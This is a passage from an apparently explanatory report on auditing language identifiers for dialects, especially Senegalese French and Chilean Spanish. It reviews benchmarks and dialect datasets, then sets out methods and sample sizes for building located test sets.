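The drop in scores on SMOL mainly reflects missing labels, since most of it disappears when only languages the identifiers cover are counted. Ojo and colleagues take the lower scores on SMOL and tweets as evidence that identifiers struggle with informal, real-world text, an interpretation that fits the tweets better.

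Scores also fall on tweets for large languages. GlotLID scored 75.4 on the two best-resourced languages in the tweets, compared with 99.7 on the six best-resourced languages in FLORES. The size of the fall varies between collections. On a different set of social-media posts, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues measured 85.8 for GlotLID and 88.7 for OpenLID-v2 on covered languages.

A test set of formal text would also contain little Chilean voseo. In *Language identification for dataset building*, Burchell recommends using a test set from the same domain as the text to be sorted, and treating any result on fewer than five to seven tokens with extreme suspicion. Many online comments are that short.

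A classifier trained mostly on informal text can also score badly on formal text with the same label. OpenLID's F1 on Yue Chinese, the language group that includes Cantonese, was 0.006. Its Yue training text was mostly colloquial, while the FLORES test sentences were formal. Four native speakers looked at both and could not confidently tell formal Yue from other Chinese in traditional characters.

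Most benchmarks also allow only one correct language per text. Ojo and colleagues built a second test from sentences that mix two languages and checked whether an identifier's top two guesses were the right pair. The best result was OpenLID's, which got the pair right for 16% of the sentences mixing Basque and Spanish. Most results were close to zero. None of the ten pairs includes French, so the test does not cover the mix of French and Wolof that one might expect in Senegalese comments.

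### Close languages

A language identifier can do well overall and badly on a group of similar languages. OpenLID-v3, the newest version, has an F1 of 97.7 on FLORES+ and 96.1 on the UDHR. Fedorova and colleagues also tested it on Twitter users who write in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, which are largely mutually intelligible. OpenLID-v3 identified the correct language for 76% of the Bosnian users, 55% of the Croatian users and 31% of those who wrote Serbian in Latin letters. These percentages are rough because the test covers fewer than 140 users, but they are far below the general scores.

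The previous version labelled some Serbian text as Bosnian because it had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic letters but none for Serbian in Latin letters, which many Serbs use. When annotators checked the text it had labelled Bosnian in a large web corpus, half was Serbian. Speakers of Serbian could notice this because Bosnian and Serbian have separate codes. Labelling a page of Chilean Spanish as Galician would be the same kind of error, but no one could tell from the Spanish total that the page was missing.

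Fedorova and colleagues also examined the system's errors on transcripts of parliamentary debates. About 22% of the errors they sampled involved colloquial or ungrammatical text, with run-on sentences and interjections. The system most often put such text in a class for material that is not language, such as code or broken characters. A developer would normally delete text in that class. The transcripts are South Slavic, so this is only weak evidence that colloquial French or Spanish could be deleted too.

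FLORES-200 does not specifically test sentences that are correct in two languages, so Tichý and Libovický (2026), in *CHALIS*, collected 642 short sentences that annotators accepted as both Spanish and Catalan. GlotLID labelled 81% of them Spanish, 12% Catalan and 7% something else. OpenLID labelled 72% Spanish and 1% Catalan, and wrongly assigned the remaining 27% to other languages, even though every sentence was correct Spanish. The sentences average under six words, so the result applies more to comments and headlines than to whole pages.

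### How an average hides a dialect

Even a test set that includes some dialect text can hide a serious problem. Suppose an identifier has a recall of 0.99 on standard French and only 0.60 on one regional dialect. These numbers are invented for illustration. If d is the share of dialect texts in the test set, the recall for French as a whole is

recall = (1 − d) × 0.99 + d × 0.60

| Dialect share of the French test texts | Recall for French |
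|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 |
| 2% | 0.982 |
| 10% | 0.951 |
| 50% | 0.795 |
| 100% | 0.600 |

With 2% dialect, a French recall of 0.982 looks excellent. In a test of 1,012 French sentences, about 20 would be in the dialect, and the identifier would get 8 of them wrong, along with about 10 standard sentences. The developer would have no label showing that 8 of the 18 errors were in dialect sentences. If the identifier missed every dialect sentence, the recall for French would still be 0.970.

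The result for French is then averaged with those for all the other languages. Raising the dialect share from 2% to 50% lowers recall for French by 0.187, from 0.982 to 0.795. Over 200 languages, that lowers the macro-average by about 0.0009, or 0.1 percentage points. The macro-average of F1, which developers report more often, would fall by only about half as much if precision stayed at 0.99. The best identifiers differ by more than that on FLORES+, so someone comparing them would not notice the drop.

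Giving every language equal weight in a benchmark's average keeps small varieties from being outweighed by large ones only if they have their own label. Senegalese French has no label, so its weight depends on its share of the French lines.

### Arabic has separate codes

Language identification can perform poorly on regional dialects even when a benchmark labels them, as Arabic shows. FLORES-200 has separate test sentences for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and for eight regional dialects, including Egyptian and Moroccan. OpenLID's overall F1 was 0.927, but Burchell, who led the work on it, reports an F1 of only 0.23 for Arabic. Among the dialects, Moroccan scored highest at 0.49, while Najdi, from central Saudi Arabia, scored 0.02. Excluding the eight dialects raises the overall F1 to 0.959.

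Uneven training data partly explains this. OpenLID's developers had about 7 million lines of Modern Standard Arabic, 23,194 of Najdi and 1,598 of Ta'izzi-Adeni, a dialect of Yemen. But Burchell reports that cleaner data and a second, specialised classifier did not solve the problem, and notes that the dialects have no sharp borders between them.

The 0.23 reflects OpenLID's failure to tell the kinds of Arabic apart, so it is not an estimate of how well an identifier would do on Senegalese French. A Moroccan sentence labelled as Egyptian counts as an error, yet it would still end up in a corpus of Arabic. For a Senegalese page, the identifier only has to recognize the language as French, which should be much easier. The Arabic result does show that an identifier can score 0.93 overall and still fail across a whole group of varieties, a failure that was visible here because the varieties had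 separate labels.

OpenLID-v3 merges the eight dialects into a single Arabic label, so confusing one dialect with another no longer lowers its score. The test sentences are still separated by dialect, so an auditor can run the identifier on the Moroccan sentences alone, count how many it labels as Arabic, and do the same for the Egyptian ones. FLORES+, the UDHR and CommonLID don't divide French or Spanish this way, so an auditor needs other datasets that separate the national varieties of each language.

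## Which countries the dialect datasets cover

Some datasets separate national varieties of a language. Each text is labelled with a country, such as Belgium or Canada, and a classifier has to predict that label. This differs from language identification because a classifier for varieties of French is built for text already known to be French. Given a page from Senegal, it outputs the closest match among its country labels, which doesn't show whether an ordinary language identifier would have labelled the page French or Wolof.

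A good score at identifying languages is weak evidence of a good score at identifying national varieties. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) tested the same method on both tasks. It reached a macro-averaged F1 of 0.956 on a test with 1,940 languages and 0.72 on a test of national varieties, where a fastText classifier scored 0.53.

### Shared tasks on similar languages

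Many of these datasets come from VarDial, a workshop on similar languages and dialects whose organisers release labelled texts and rank teams on how well they classify them. From 2014 to 2017 they ran the Discriminating between Similar Languages (DSL) tasks, which used short news excerpts, each labelled with its country of publication. The Spanish texts came from Spain and Argentina, with some from Mexico in 2016 and Peru in 2017. In the 2016 and 2017 editions, the French texts came only from France and Canada. The winning system in 2016 correctly identified 95.8% of the Canadian texts and 94.0% of those from France.

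The 2024 edition, DSL-ML, has 14 labels over five languages, according to the organisers' report in *VarDial 2024*. English, Portuguese and Spanish have two labels each, and the Spanish pair is again Spain and Argentina. French has Belgium, Canada, France and Switzerland. The other four labels are Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian, which are counted together as the fifth language. The best macro-averaged F1 was 0.82 for Spanish and only 0.39 for French. The French test has 3,000 texts per country, so random guessing would score about 0.25.

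### FreCDo

Most of the French in DSL-ML comes from an earlier corpus, *FreCDo*. Găman, Domingues and colleagues (2022) collected its 413,522 passages of up to three sentences from news sites in the same four countries, and labelled each passage by its site. To keep a classifier from succeeding by learning a newspaper's style or the topics of the day, they took the training and test passages from different sites and used different search words, with war and Ukraine for training and Covid and global warming for testing. They also replaced the names of people and places with a marker.

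Their best classifier, built on the French language model CamemBERT, put 55.8% of the test passages in the right country, with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.397. Always answering "Belgium" would have been right for 41.5%. The classifier was guided partly by regional words such as *septante* and *nonante*, which Belgians and Swiss use for 70 and 90. It was also guided by *francs*, which points to Switzerland because of the currency but isn't a feature of Swiss French.

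Jauhiainen, Jauhiainen and Lindén (2022), in *Italian Language and Dialect Identification and Regional French Variety Detection*, found only 169 distinct lines among the corpus's 34,003 Canadian training lines. When trained on all the available data, the system they entered in a VarDial task on this corpus labelled 15,518 of the 36,733 test passages Swiss and 28 Canadian. When trained only on the small validation set, it labelled 28 Swiss and 6,188 Canadian. An auditor who uses a variety classifier to count pages by country should expect the counts to depend partly on the classifier's training data.

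Găman and colleagues wanted to include more countries, such as Algeria and Lebanon, but "did not find sufficient French news samples from other French speaking countries". They don't mention Senegal, whose press publishes in French, much of it online, so the shortage probably has more to do with how they searched than with a lack of French news.

### Newer and more specialised sets

Chaoui and Khoury (2026), in *QFrBLiMa*, built a classification corpus of 938,484 French texts, half from Quebec and half from France, to accompany a benchmark that they also used to test language models. The corpus is more varied than FreCDo, with news, encyclopedia articles, parliamentary debates, official reports, transcribed speech and informal web posts, and each genre has equal numbers of Quebec and French texts. The labels again come from the source of each text, which seems to teach a classifier only part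 of the regional vocabulary. Chaoui and Khoury tested their trained classifiers on pairs of sentences that differ in one regional term, such as *casse-tête* in Quebec and *puzzle* in France, both meaning a jigsaw. The best classifier ranked 72.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Common Ground, Diverse Roots*, Lopetegui, Riabi and Seddah (2024) present what they believe is the first dataset for a Caribbean variety of Spanish. Three Cubans labelled 1,762 tweets from July 2021 as Cuban, not Cuban or impossible to tell. They could note that a tweet looked Chilean, but the dataset has no Chilean label.

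| Dataset | French from | Spanish from | Senegal | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSL tasks, 2014–2017 | France, Canada | Spain, Argentina, Mexico, Peru | No | No |
| FreCDo, 2022 | Belgium, Canada, France, Switzerland | None | No | No |
| DSL-ML, 2024 | Belgium, Canada, France, Switzerland | Spain, Argentina | No | No |
| Cuban tweets, 2024 | None | Cuba, not Cuba | No | No |
| Quebec classification corpus, 2026 | Quebec, France | None | No | No |

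Speech datasets are not much better for Senegal. *Voxlect* (2025), a benchmark for recognising dialects from recordings, has a single French label for the whole of Africa.

### A wider list from country domains

Chile does appear in CEREAL, which labels documents by web address. Dunn's study of seven languages uses the same kind of label and includes both Chile and Senegal. It covers every country that had enough text in the web and Twitter corpora described earlier. For Spanish, a country needed 15 million words in each corpus, and 17 varieties qualified. The threshold for French was lower. The web corpus supplied 13 French varieties: Algeria, Belgium, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, France, French Polynesia, Grenada, Luxembourg, New Caledonia, Réunion, Senegal, Switzerland and Tunisia. Canada, which is in all the other French sets, is missing. Twitter had enough French for only four varieties,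 which did not include Senegal.

Dunn joined the text from each country into samples of exactly 1,000 words to reduce the effect of a few posts by tourists or other outsiders. He represented each sample's grammar using a list of constructions that a program had learned for each language from separate text. A construction is a sequence of slots, each of which can require a particular word, a part of speech or a type of meaning. "He gave Bill coffee" and "Bill sent him letters" both fit a construction with slots for a noun, a verb of transfer, a living being and another noun. A classifier then learned how much weight to give each construction for each country, and Dunn tested it on samples not used in training.

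| Variety | F1 on web text | F1 on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| French, Senegal | 0.98 | Not included |
| French, France | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| French, all varieties | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Spanish, Chile | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Spanish, Spain | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Spanish, all varieties | 0.95 | 0.94 |

A classifier that used single words instead of constructions scored 1.00 for every language. Dunn attributes this partly to place names, so he prefers grammar.

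The weights also measure how similar two varieties are. Dunn groups Senegal, Burkina Faso and Cameroon as African varieties, separate from those of North Africa. Senegal and Burkina Faso are one of the closest pairs in the French set, as one would expect of two former French colonies in West Africa. The Spanish results are harder to explain. Chile is closest to Costa Rica and Spain and least like Argentina, even though Chile and Argentina share a very long border.

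The 0.98 score is a doubtful measure of how distinctive Senegalese French is. The same method separates the Russian on Haitian web addresses from other Russian with an F1 of 0.99, though there is no known Haitian dialect of Russian. The classifier is probably detecting which kinds of website use each country's domain. Găman and colleagues kept websites separate between training and testing, but Dunn doesn't report doing so. His samples are also about twelve times as long as the FreCDo test passages, so each contains far more evidence. A score near 0.98 on 1,000 words of mixed text is therefore little help to an auditor who wants to know how well a program could place a single page or comment.

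The study is still useful as an inventory of the varieties in the web corpus. Each variety had at least 14,500 samples for training and testing, so the corpus contains at least 14.5 million words of French from Senegalese web addresses.

### Texts that fit several countries

Most of these datasets label each text with one country, but many texts don't belong to just one. The Senegalese news sentence with *dibiterie* could have run in a Paris newspaper without that word. The label records where a text appeared, and the same text might not look foreign elsewhere.

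People can't reliably recover such labels either. Lopetegui and colleagues report that annotators who tried to tell Argentine from Peninsular Spanish in the DSL data were right 54.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In 2023, researchers had people annotate part of the data again with the added option "both or neither", and about a third of the Spanish training texts (1,131 of 3,467) received that label.

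This puts a ceiling on the score that any classifier can reach. In *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny* (2023), Keleg and Magdy work it out. If a text is valid in n countries and the dataset lists only one of them, a perfect classifier has to guess, and it picks the listed one 1/n of the time:

maximum accuracy = Σ p(n) / n, where p(n) is the share of texts valid in exactly n countries.

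If 60% of the texts fit one country and 40% fit two, the maximum accuracy is 0.60 + 0.40/2 = 0.80. This maximum drops quickly as the number of countries grows. In a hypothetical Spanish test with 20 countries, where half of the sentences fit all of them, it is 0.50 + 0.50/20, or about 0.53. A low score may therefore be due to overly narrow labels rather than a bad classifier.

*Curriculum Learning and Pseudo-Labeling Improve the Generalization of Multi-Label Arabic Dialect Identification* (2026) cites evidence that even moderately long Arabic sentences can be acceptable in several dialects, so the ambiguity does not seem to be limited to very short texts. Single labels also cause problems in training, because a classifier trained on a sentence collected in Egypt learns that the sentence is wrong for every other country.

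### Multi-label datasets and scoring

The proposed remedy is to let a text have several country labels, but it is difficult to find out which ones apply. Native speakers are better at spotting texts that are not in their own variety than at identifying those that are, so a full annotation needs people from every country in the set. Bernier-Colborne, Goutte and Léger (2023), in *Dialect and Variant Identification as a Multi-Label Classification Task*, looked for an easier way in FreCDo by searching for near-copies. To score the similarity of two texts, they divided the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other by their combined length, and subtracted the result from 1. Among pairs with a similarity of at least 0.8, they found 6,044 with different country labels. The texts in many of these pairs differed only in details such as the style of quotation marks. They read a sample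 to find a similarity threshold above which a real dialect difference was unlikely, and gave both texts in every pair above it the labels of both.

Near-copy detection finds only text that more than one site published. DSL-ML used it to label its French texts, and only 0.6% of the French training texts got more than one label, compared with 32.6% of the Spanish ones, which people labelled. French news from Belgium and France surely overlaps by more than 0.6%. The method found no near-copies in the French test texts, so each has a single label. This may be partly why the French scores are so low.

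Lopetegui and colleagues averaged the probability of a classifier's top answer over the rounds of training, then ranked texts from the lowest average to the highest, so the texts the classifier was least sure about came first. In the Spanish DSL data, people had marked 63% of the top 500 texts "both or neither", compared with 39% of the texts in a random list. The ranking can speed up annotation but not replace it.

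Allowing several labels per text also changes the scoring. Suppose a sentence from a Belgian site would also be acceptable in France, and a classifier predicts only France. If the sentence is labelled only Belgium, the prediction counts as a false alarm for France and a miss for Belgium. If it has both labels, the prediction is correct for France but still a miss for Belgium. A multi-label classifier estimates a separate probability for each country and predicts every country above 0.5, so it can get both right. F1 is still computed for each country and then averaged. DSL-ML adds a stricter measure, the share of texts with several labels for which the classifier predicts exactly the right set. The best Spanish system scored 55% on it.

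Some gains come from the new labels alone. *VarDial 2024* reviews research in which adding labels to a set of Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian tweets raised an existing system's accuracy by 4.1 points, and about two thirds of the false positives in Arabic turned out not to be errors. Other gains come from changing the classifier. Bernier-Colborne and colleagues trained single-label and multi-label versions on the French data. The multi-label version's macro-averaged F1 was 0.225 (71%) higher on texts with several labels and about equal on the rest.

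An auditor measuring recall can avoid most of this difficulty, because a French page from Dakar should be labeled French no matter which other countries it could have come from.

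## Building a test set from texts of known location

No existing collection is suitable for measuring recall on Senegalese French or Chilean Spanish. Dunn's web corpus and CEREAL have plenty of text from Senegal and Chile, but, like CommonLID, they over-represent text that identifiers already recognise. An auditor therefore has to build a new test set, and a matching one from France or Spain for comparison.

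### Choosing places and collecting posts

For *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) collected English tweets from within 25 kilometres of 927 airports, using each airport to represent the surrounding city. Airports are easy to list for the whole world, but sampling around them favours large cities. Within one country, an auditor can instead pick towns from a census and set a quota for each.

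Without quotas, a test set can end up representing a whole country with the language of one city. *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Mohamed Eida and colleagues, which showed that Sa'idi Arabic, a variety from the south of Egypt, is poorly represented online. A set of Egyptian tweets can therefore be labeled with the right country and still contain little Sa'idi Arabic. If nearly every text in a Senegalese set comes from Dakar, the auditor should label the set as Dakar rather than Senegal.

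Some users attach GPS coordinates to their posts, which gives the most precise location, but these users are not typical. Huang and Carley (2019), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Geotagging Behavior on Twitter*, examined more than 40 billion tweets from 20 million users. Under 3% of the Korean-speaking users geotagged their tweets, compared with over 40% of the Indonesian-speaking users.

Pavalanathan and Eisenstein (2015), in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data*, compared tweets with coordinates, 1.24% of all messages, with tweets from users who named a city in their profile, in the ten largest metropolitan areas in the United States. Users who shared coordinates appeared, from their first names and US birth records, to be about two years younger on average and slightly more often women. They also used more regional non-standard words, 3.9 per 10,000 words against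 2.6. A test set of posts with coordinates would therefore contain more dialect than other posts from the same city, and could make an identifier look worse than it is on ordinary local posts. Profile locations are a reasonable alternative, since they almost always agreed with the coordinates when a user had both.

Many geotagged tweets aren't everyday writing by local people. Tsou and Zhang (2017), in *Identifying Data Noises, User Biases, and System Errors in Geo-tagged Twitter Messages*, used a field that records which app sent each tweet to trace 29% of those from San Diego and 53% of those from Columbus, Ohio, to spam, bots and partly automated accounts. They also found that 57.3% of the San Diego tweets lay outside the area they had requested, and that 1% of users had written 16% of the total. An auditor should check the coordinates again after downloading, discard posts from automated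 apps and limit the number of posts per author.

### After Twitter

Nearly all of this research used Twitter, now called X, because its data was easy to get. *A Blue Start* (2025) describes a free stream that gave researchers up to 1% of all tweets. Twitter restricted public access in 2023, according to *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026). The restriction affects older datasets too. *NADI 2022* (2022), a competition on Arabic dialects, gave participants ten million unlabelled tweets as a list of IDs, with a script to download the text. Rebuilding that collection now requires access to X. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also list a Twitter dataset for language identification among those that researchers may no longer use.

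Both *A Blue Start* and the moderation study used Bluesky, a similar network whose posts remain public. The moderation study's team wrote a program that takes a list of accounts and requests all their posts from Bluesky's public server. An auditor could do the same with accounts whose profiles name a town in Senegal or Chile, though there may be few Senegalese ones.

Reddit, a site divided into discussion communities, is another source. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (Wong, 2026) uses it to study New Zealand English. Reddit tightened its access rules in 2023, so Wong used Pushshift, an archive of the site's top 40,000 communities. The posts have no coordinates, and their only link to New Zealand is that they appeared in communities such as r/newzealand, which anyone in the world can join.

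Readers' comments under local news articles are a third possible source, and perhaps the best for Senegal. The auditor knows the site's country but not the commenter's, and some of the comments will come from Senegalese people abroad.

### Establishing the language

Some of the posts an auditor collects from a place will be in French and some in other languages. Sorting them with the identifier under test would reintroduce the same bias.

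**Authors who write in one language.** *Incorporating Dialectal Variability for Socially Equitable Language Identification* (Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2017) assigns a language to each author instead of each tweet. If an author had at least 20 tweets and an identifier gave 95% of them the same language, Jurgens and colleagues assigned that language to all of the author's tweets, even those the identifier had labelled differently. They did this separately with two identifiers, so that the set would not reflect the faults of only one. In the resulting 97.8 million tweets, 9.4% had a label from one of the identifiers that differed from the author's language. Jurgens and colleagues read 500 of these and found that the identifier was wrong in 98.6% of them. If that rate holds for the rest, only about 0.13% of all the tweets were in a different language from the one assigned to their author.

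This method tends to leave out authors whose writing the identifier often fails to recognise. Suppose an identifier recognises 99% of the posts by speakers of standard French and 90% of those by speakers of some dialect. An author with exactly 20 posts qualifies if the identifier recognises at least 19 of them, so 98% of the standard speakers qualify but only 39% of the dialect speakers, and those who qualify are the ones whose posts it recognised most reliably. If an auditor selects authors with the identifier being tested, its recall on their posts will also be at least 0.95, however badly it does on everyone else's. It is safer to select authors by running a different identifier, with a lower threshold, on their longer posts, which are easier to identify, and then to test on their short ones.

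The 95% rule also excludes people who regularly write in two languages. Many people in Dakar probably write in both French and Wolof, so a test set of single-language authors could miss much of the French written there.

**Keywords.** Jurgens and colleagues also built a test set without using a language identifier. They drew 62 boxes around major cities in 25 countries with English-speaking populations and collected the 984,000 tweets sent from inside them in January 2016 that contained at least one of 385 terms. The terms came from English word lists about influenza, psychological well-being and attitudes to time, so nearly all the tweets should have been in English, and 99.4% of a random sample of 1,000 were. The share of the tweets that an identifier labels as English therefore estimates its recall for English.

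Keyword search takes little effort and works for any place, but the keywords must be rare in the area's other languages. In Dakar, a Wolof post may include French words, so a list of common French words would collect some Wolof too. Keywords also make the test easier, because every post contains at least one word in standard spelling that is evidence for the right language. The search excludes short comments in which every word has a non-standard spelling, the kind of text an identifier is most likely to miss.

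The most direct method is to have local speakers read a random sample of posts and mark the language of each. This is practical for a large language in one city. The NADI organisers had two native speakers label each of 500 tweets for each of ten Arab countries.

Readers make mistakes too. Some CommonLID volunteers marked an entire page with the "select all" button, so "Post a Comment" was labeled Indonesian, Vietnamese and Swahili as well as English. Showing readers one post at a time would prevent this. Only 12.9% of CommonLID's lines had more than one reader, so the number of errors in the rest is unknown. Readers may also differ from the writers. For *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, three people from each country judged the texts, and most were young and were university students or graduates.

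The three methods fail in different ways, so an auditor can use each to check the others. Only reading needs neither an identifier nor a standard spelling, and it should supply the final labels whenever the auditor has the resources to do it.

### Balancing topics

Posts from Dakar and Lyon differ in subject as well as in dialect. If one set is mostly about football and the other about politics, a difference in recall may have nothing to do with dialect. Dunn and colleagues controlled for this with sub-corpora, small collections of tweets all built the same way. They chose 250 common English words, such as *time*, *people*, *money* and *school*, and left out grammatical words like *the* and words tied to one subject like *Biden*. Each sub-corpus has one tweet for each of the 250 words, about 3,910 words in all, and no tweet appears twice. A sub-corpus from Lagos and one from London therefore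 have the same number of tweets containing *money*. The method produced 86,186 sub-corpora from 130 countries.

The balance is only partial, because the keyword is one word in a tweet of about 16 and the rest can be about anything. *Covid* is also on the list, and people in different countries said different things about it.

Dunn and colleagues built these sets to compare language models and selected the English tweets with two identifiers. That suits their purpose but not a test of identifiers. An audit should reverse the order, with readers first confirming the language and the auditor then using keywords to select from the confirmed posts. Three posts for each of 250 French words would give 750 texts from Senegal to match with 750 from France. The words should be about equally common in both countries. The auditor should also score a random sample of the confirmed posts, because the keyword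 sample leaves out posts without any standard spelling.

Length needs matching as well, since identifiers do worse on short texts.

### Place names, visitors and migrants

The words that best distinguish one place from another are mostly names. Pavalanathan and Eisenstein listed the 25 most distinctive words for each of ten metropolitan areas, under each method of locating tweets. The lists contained 185 names of people, places and organisations and only 24 non-standard words. Wong found that classifiers trained to tell Reddit communities apart also relied heavily on place names.

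Names can mislead a language identifier. *Mbour*, a town in Senegal, and *Ndiaye*, a common surname, begin with letter pairs that are typical of Wolof and rare in French. If an identifier does badly on Senegalese posts, the cause may be the names rather than the dialect. An auditor can check by scoring every text twice, once as written and once with the names deleted. The difference between the scores shows how much of the loss is due to names, but the score on the original text is the one that matters for a corpus, because real pages contain names. Deleting names is better than replacing them with a marker such as "PLACE", which would add letter patterns that were not in the original.

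Someone who posts from a place may also be only visiting. The NADI organisers assigned countries partly from users' movements over time, so a single holiday tweet would not determine a user's country. Jurgens and colleagues likewise located people rather than messages. They started with users whose own geotags were reliable, placed the others at the geographic centre of their friends' locations, and repeated this across a network of 2.3 billion connections until they had located 132 million users. The method is accurate to within tens of kilometres. If a Senegalese student in Paris has friends only in Dakar, it could place the student in Dakar, which is the wrong city but may be the right location for dialect.

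Posting times are another clue to location. Wong found that activity in r/newzealand followed the New Zealand day, while activity in a joke community about maps that omit the country did not. Foreign alternatives to several New Zealand words also became slightly more common in r/newzealand during its quietest hours, which suggests that outsiders were posting. The same check could separate people in Chile from people in Spain, which are four to six hours apart, but it would be almost useless for Senegal and France, which are one or two hours apart.

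Conversations across borders cause errors even when the author's location is right. For *Arabic Dialect Identification in the Wild* (2020), native speakers judged 200 tweets from each of 18 countries and found, on average, that 91.5% were consistent with that country's dialect. Most of the rejected tweets were by people talking to users from another country, so an auditor should leave out replies to accounts abroad.

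### How well located text represents a variety

Dunn (2021), in *Representations of Language Varieties Are Reliable Given Corpus Similarity Measures*, distinguishes between the reliability and validity of text from known locations. Such text is reliable if different sources from the same place agree, and valid if it matches how people there use the language. He tested reliability by comparing web pages with tweets for 84 national varieties of nine languages, including Chilean Spanish.

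Dunn divided the text into samples of a million words, ranked the most common three-character sequences in each by frequency, and calculated how closely the rankings of two samples agreed, where 1 means identical rankings. When he compared web pages with tweets from the same country, the average agreement for French ran from 0.42 in Algeria to 0.52 in Gabon and the Democratic Republic of Congo. For Spanish it ran from 0.48 in Argentina to 0.55 in El Salvador. He reads these narrow ranges as a sign that both sources reflect the same underlying variety. The ranges would also be narrow if web writing and tweets differed enough to hide the differences between countries.

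Comparisons within a single source support that second reading.

| Samples compared | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets, same country | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tweets, different countries | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Web pages, same country | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Web pages, different countries | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Changing the country lowers the similarity by 0.02 to 0.06, a small but statistically significant amount. Changing the source lowers it much more, to around 0.5. An audit that compared web pages from Senegal with tweets from France would mostly measure the difference between web pages and tweets.

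Dunn also ranked the varieties of each language by how far they were from its average, once using web text and once using tweets. The two rankings were fairly similar for French (a correlation of 0.56) but almost unrelated for Spanish (0.05). Dunn gives little weight to the results for single languages because each has so few varieties. With 17 varieties, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.5. So there is some evidence that the same varieties of French are unusual in both web text and tweets, but none yet for Spanish.

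Validating the test set requires comparing it with something other than online text. Wong reviews a 2019 study that compared 36 word choices across the United Kingdom on Twitter and in traditional dialect data, and found that the two sources broadly matched. That is encouraging, but British English is probably among the easiest cases.

Wong's own results are more mixed. Members of r/newzealand named words they considered typical of New Zealand or thought were being replaced, and Wong counted these in six national communities. The counts followed a sensible pattern, with *footpath* outnumbering *sidewalk* seven to one in r/newzealand and almost never appearing in r/canada. But the members were mostly wrong about change, as the newer word had become the more common one in only 10 of 50 cases. A list of dialect words that speakers supply from memory therefore needs checking against real text.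 Wong also couldn't rule out an effect from non-local users, because Reddit has no information about who its users are, and did not conclude that the online communities match New Zealand English one to one.

### How many texts

The number of texts needed depends on the size of the difference that the auditor wants to detect. Suppose an identifier has a recall of 0.98 on French from France and 0.95 on French from Senegal. The usual requirement is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power), with a 5% risk of reporting one when none exists (the 5% level). For two recalls p₁ and p₂, the number of texts in each set is

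n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the bracketed sum is 0.0196 + 0.0475 = 0.0671 and the squared difference is 0.0009, so n is about 585.

| Recall on one variety | Recall on the other | Texts per variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 135 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 585 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 3,820 |

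The formula assumes that the texts are independent, but two posts by the same person are likely to share spellings and habits. With m posts per author and a correlation of r between an author's posts, the auditor needs 1 + (m − 1) × r times as many posts. With five posts per author and a correlation of 0.1, the auditor would need about 820 posts instead of 585. Taking one post per author avoids the problem.

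Adding more texts does not make up for wrong labels. If 2% of the supposedly French posts from Senegal are really in Wolof, and the identifier correctly labels them Wolof, a true recall of 0.98 will be measured as 0.96. This error of 0.02 is two thirds of the gap the audit is meant to detect. However, a test set of this size is small enough for readers to check every text.

### A plan for Senegal and Chile

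The full plan has eight sets of texts, a formal and an informal one for each country.

| Country | Formal pages | Informal posts |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | News and government sites under .sn | Comments on Senegalese news sites, Bluesky accounts |
| France | The same kinds of site under .fr | Comments on French regional news sites, Bluesky accounts |
| Chile | News and government sites under .cl | Chilean Reddit communities, Bluesky accounts |
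| Spain | The same kinds of site under .es | Spanish Reddit communities, Bluesky accounts |

For the formal sets, the auditor can label websites the way Jurgens and colleagues labelled authors. Pages from a newspaper that publishes only in French can be labelled French, even if an identifier classifies them as another language. A country domain indicates the location, though some pages will be assigned to the wrong country, and the auditor should leave out news agency reports. Dunn's web samples from one country resembled each other less than his tweet samples did, so a few pages from many sites are better than many pages from a few.

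For the informal sets, two readers from the country should label each post, with a third to settle disagreements. Senegalese readers should label the Senegalese posts as French, Wolof, mixed or other, since someone from France might reject a sentence over an unfamiliar word. If, hypothetically, 40% of the comments are in French, they will have to read about 1,460 to find 585 French ones. Mixed posts go into a separate set because neither language label fully fits them. In the Chilean posts, readers should also note any voseo or local vocabulary so that the auditor can calculate recall for those posts separately.

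Formal pages are easier to collect and probably make up most of the Senegalese French on the web, but they are the closest to standard French. An identifier could do equally well on ministry pages from Dakar and Paris and still fail to recognize many comments from Dakar as French. To control for length, the auditor can cut the formal pages into passages as short as the comments and score those too.

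An auditor needs more texts to show that the gap is larger in informal text than to show that a gap exists. If recall is 0.95 on informal Senegalese French and 0.98 on the other three French sets, the auditor needs about 930 texts in each of the four sets. Detecting the same pattern for Chile also takes about 930 texts in each Spanish set.

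## Measuring language identifiers country by country

The auditor runs the identifier on each country's test set and calculates recall, then compares the result with recall for a reference country, such as France for Senegal or Spain for Chile. Dialect is a plausible cause of a 5% miss rate on comments from Dakar only if the miss rate on comments from Lyon is lower.

### Scoring the test sets

Test texts should go through the same steps as the pages of the audited corpus. FineWeb2 uses two identifiers in turn, so a test of FineWeb2 needs both. If the first mistakes a French comment for English, the comment never reaches the second, GlotLID. The texts should also be cleaned in the same way. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues lowercased all text and removed digits and punctuation, which made identifiers more robust on unusual text, so an auditor who does this when the corpus builder did not could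 overestimate recall.

Recall also needs to be calculated both before and after applying the confidence threshold. The rule Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb2 keeps a document labelled French only if the identifier's confidence is at least about 0.82. In their experiments, a threshold of 0.80 removed 12.2% of documents labelled French, and a threshold of 0.867 removed 15%. They did not break down the removed documents by country.

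The auditor should then record where the lost texts went. Here is an invented result for 1,000 informal French posts from each country:

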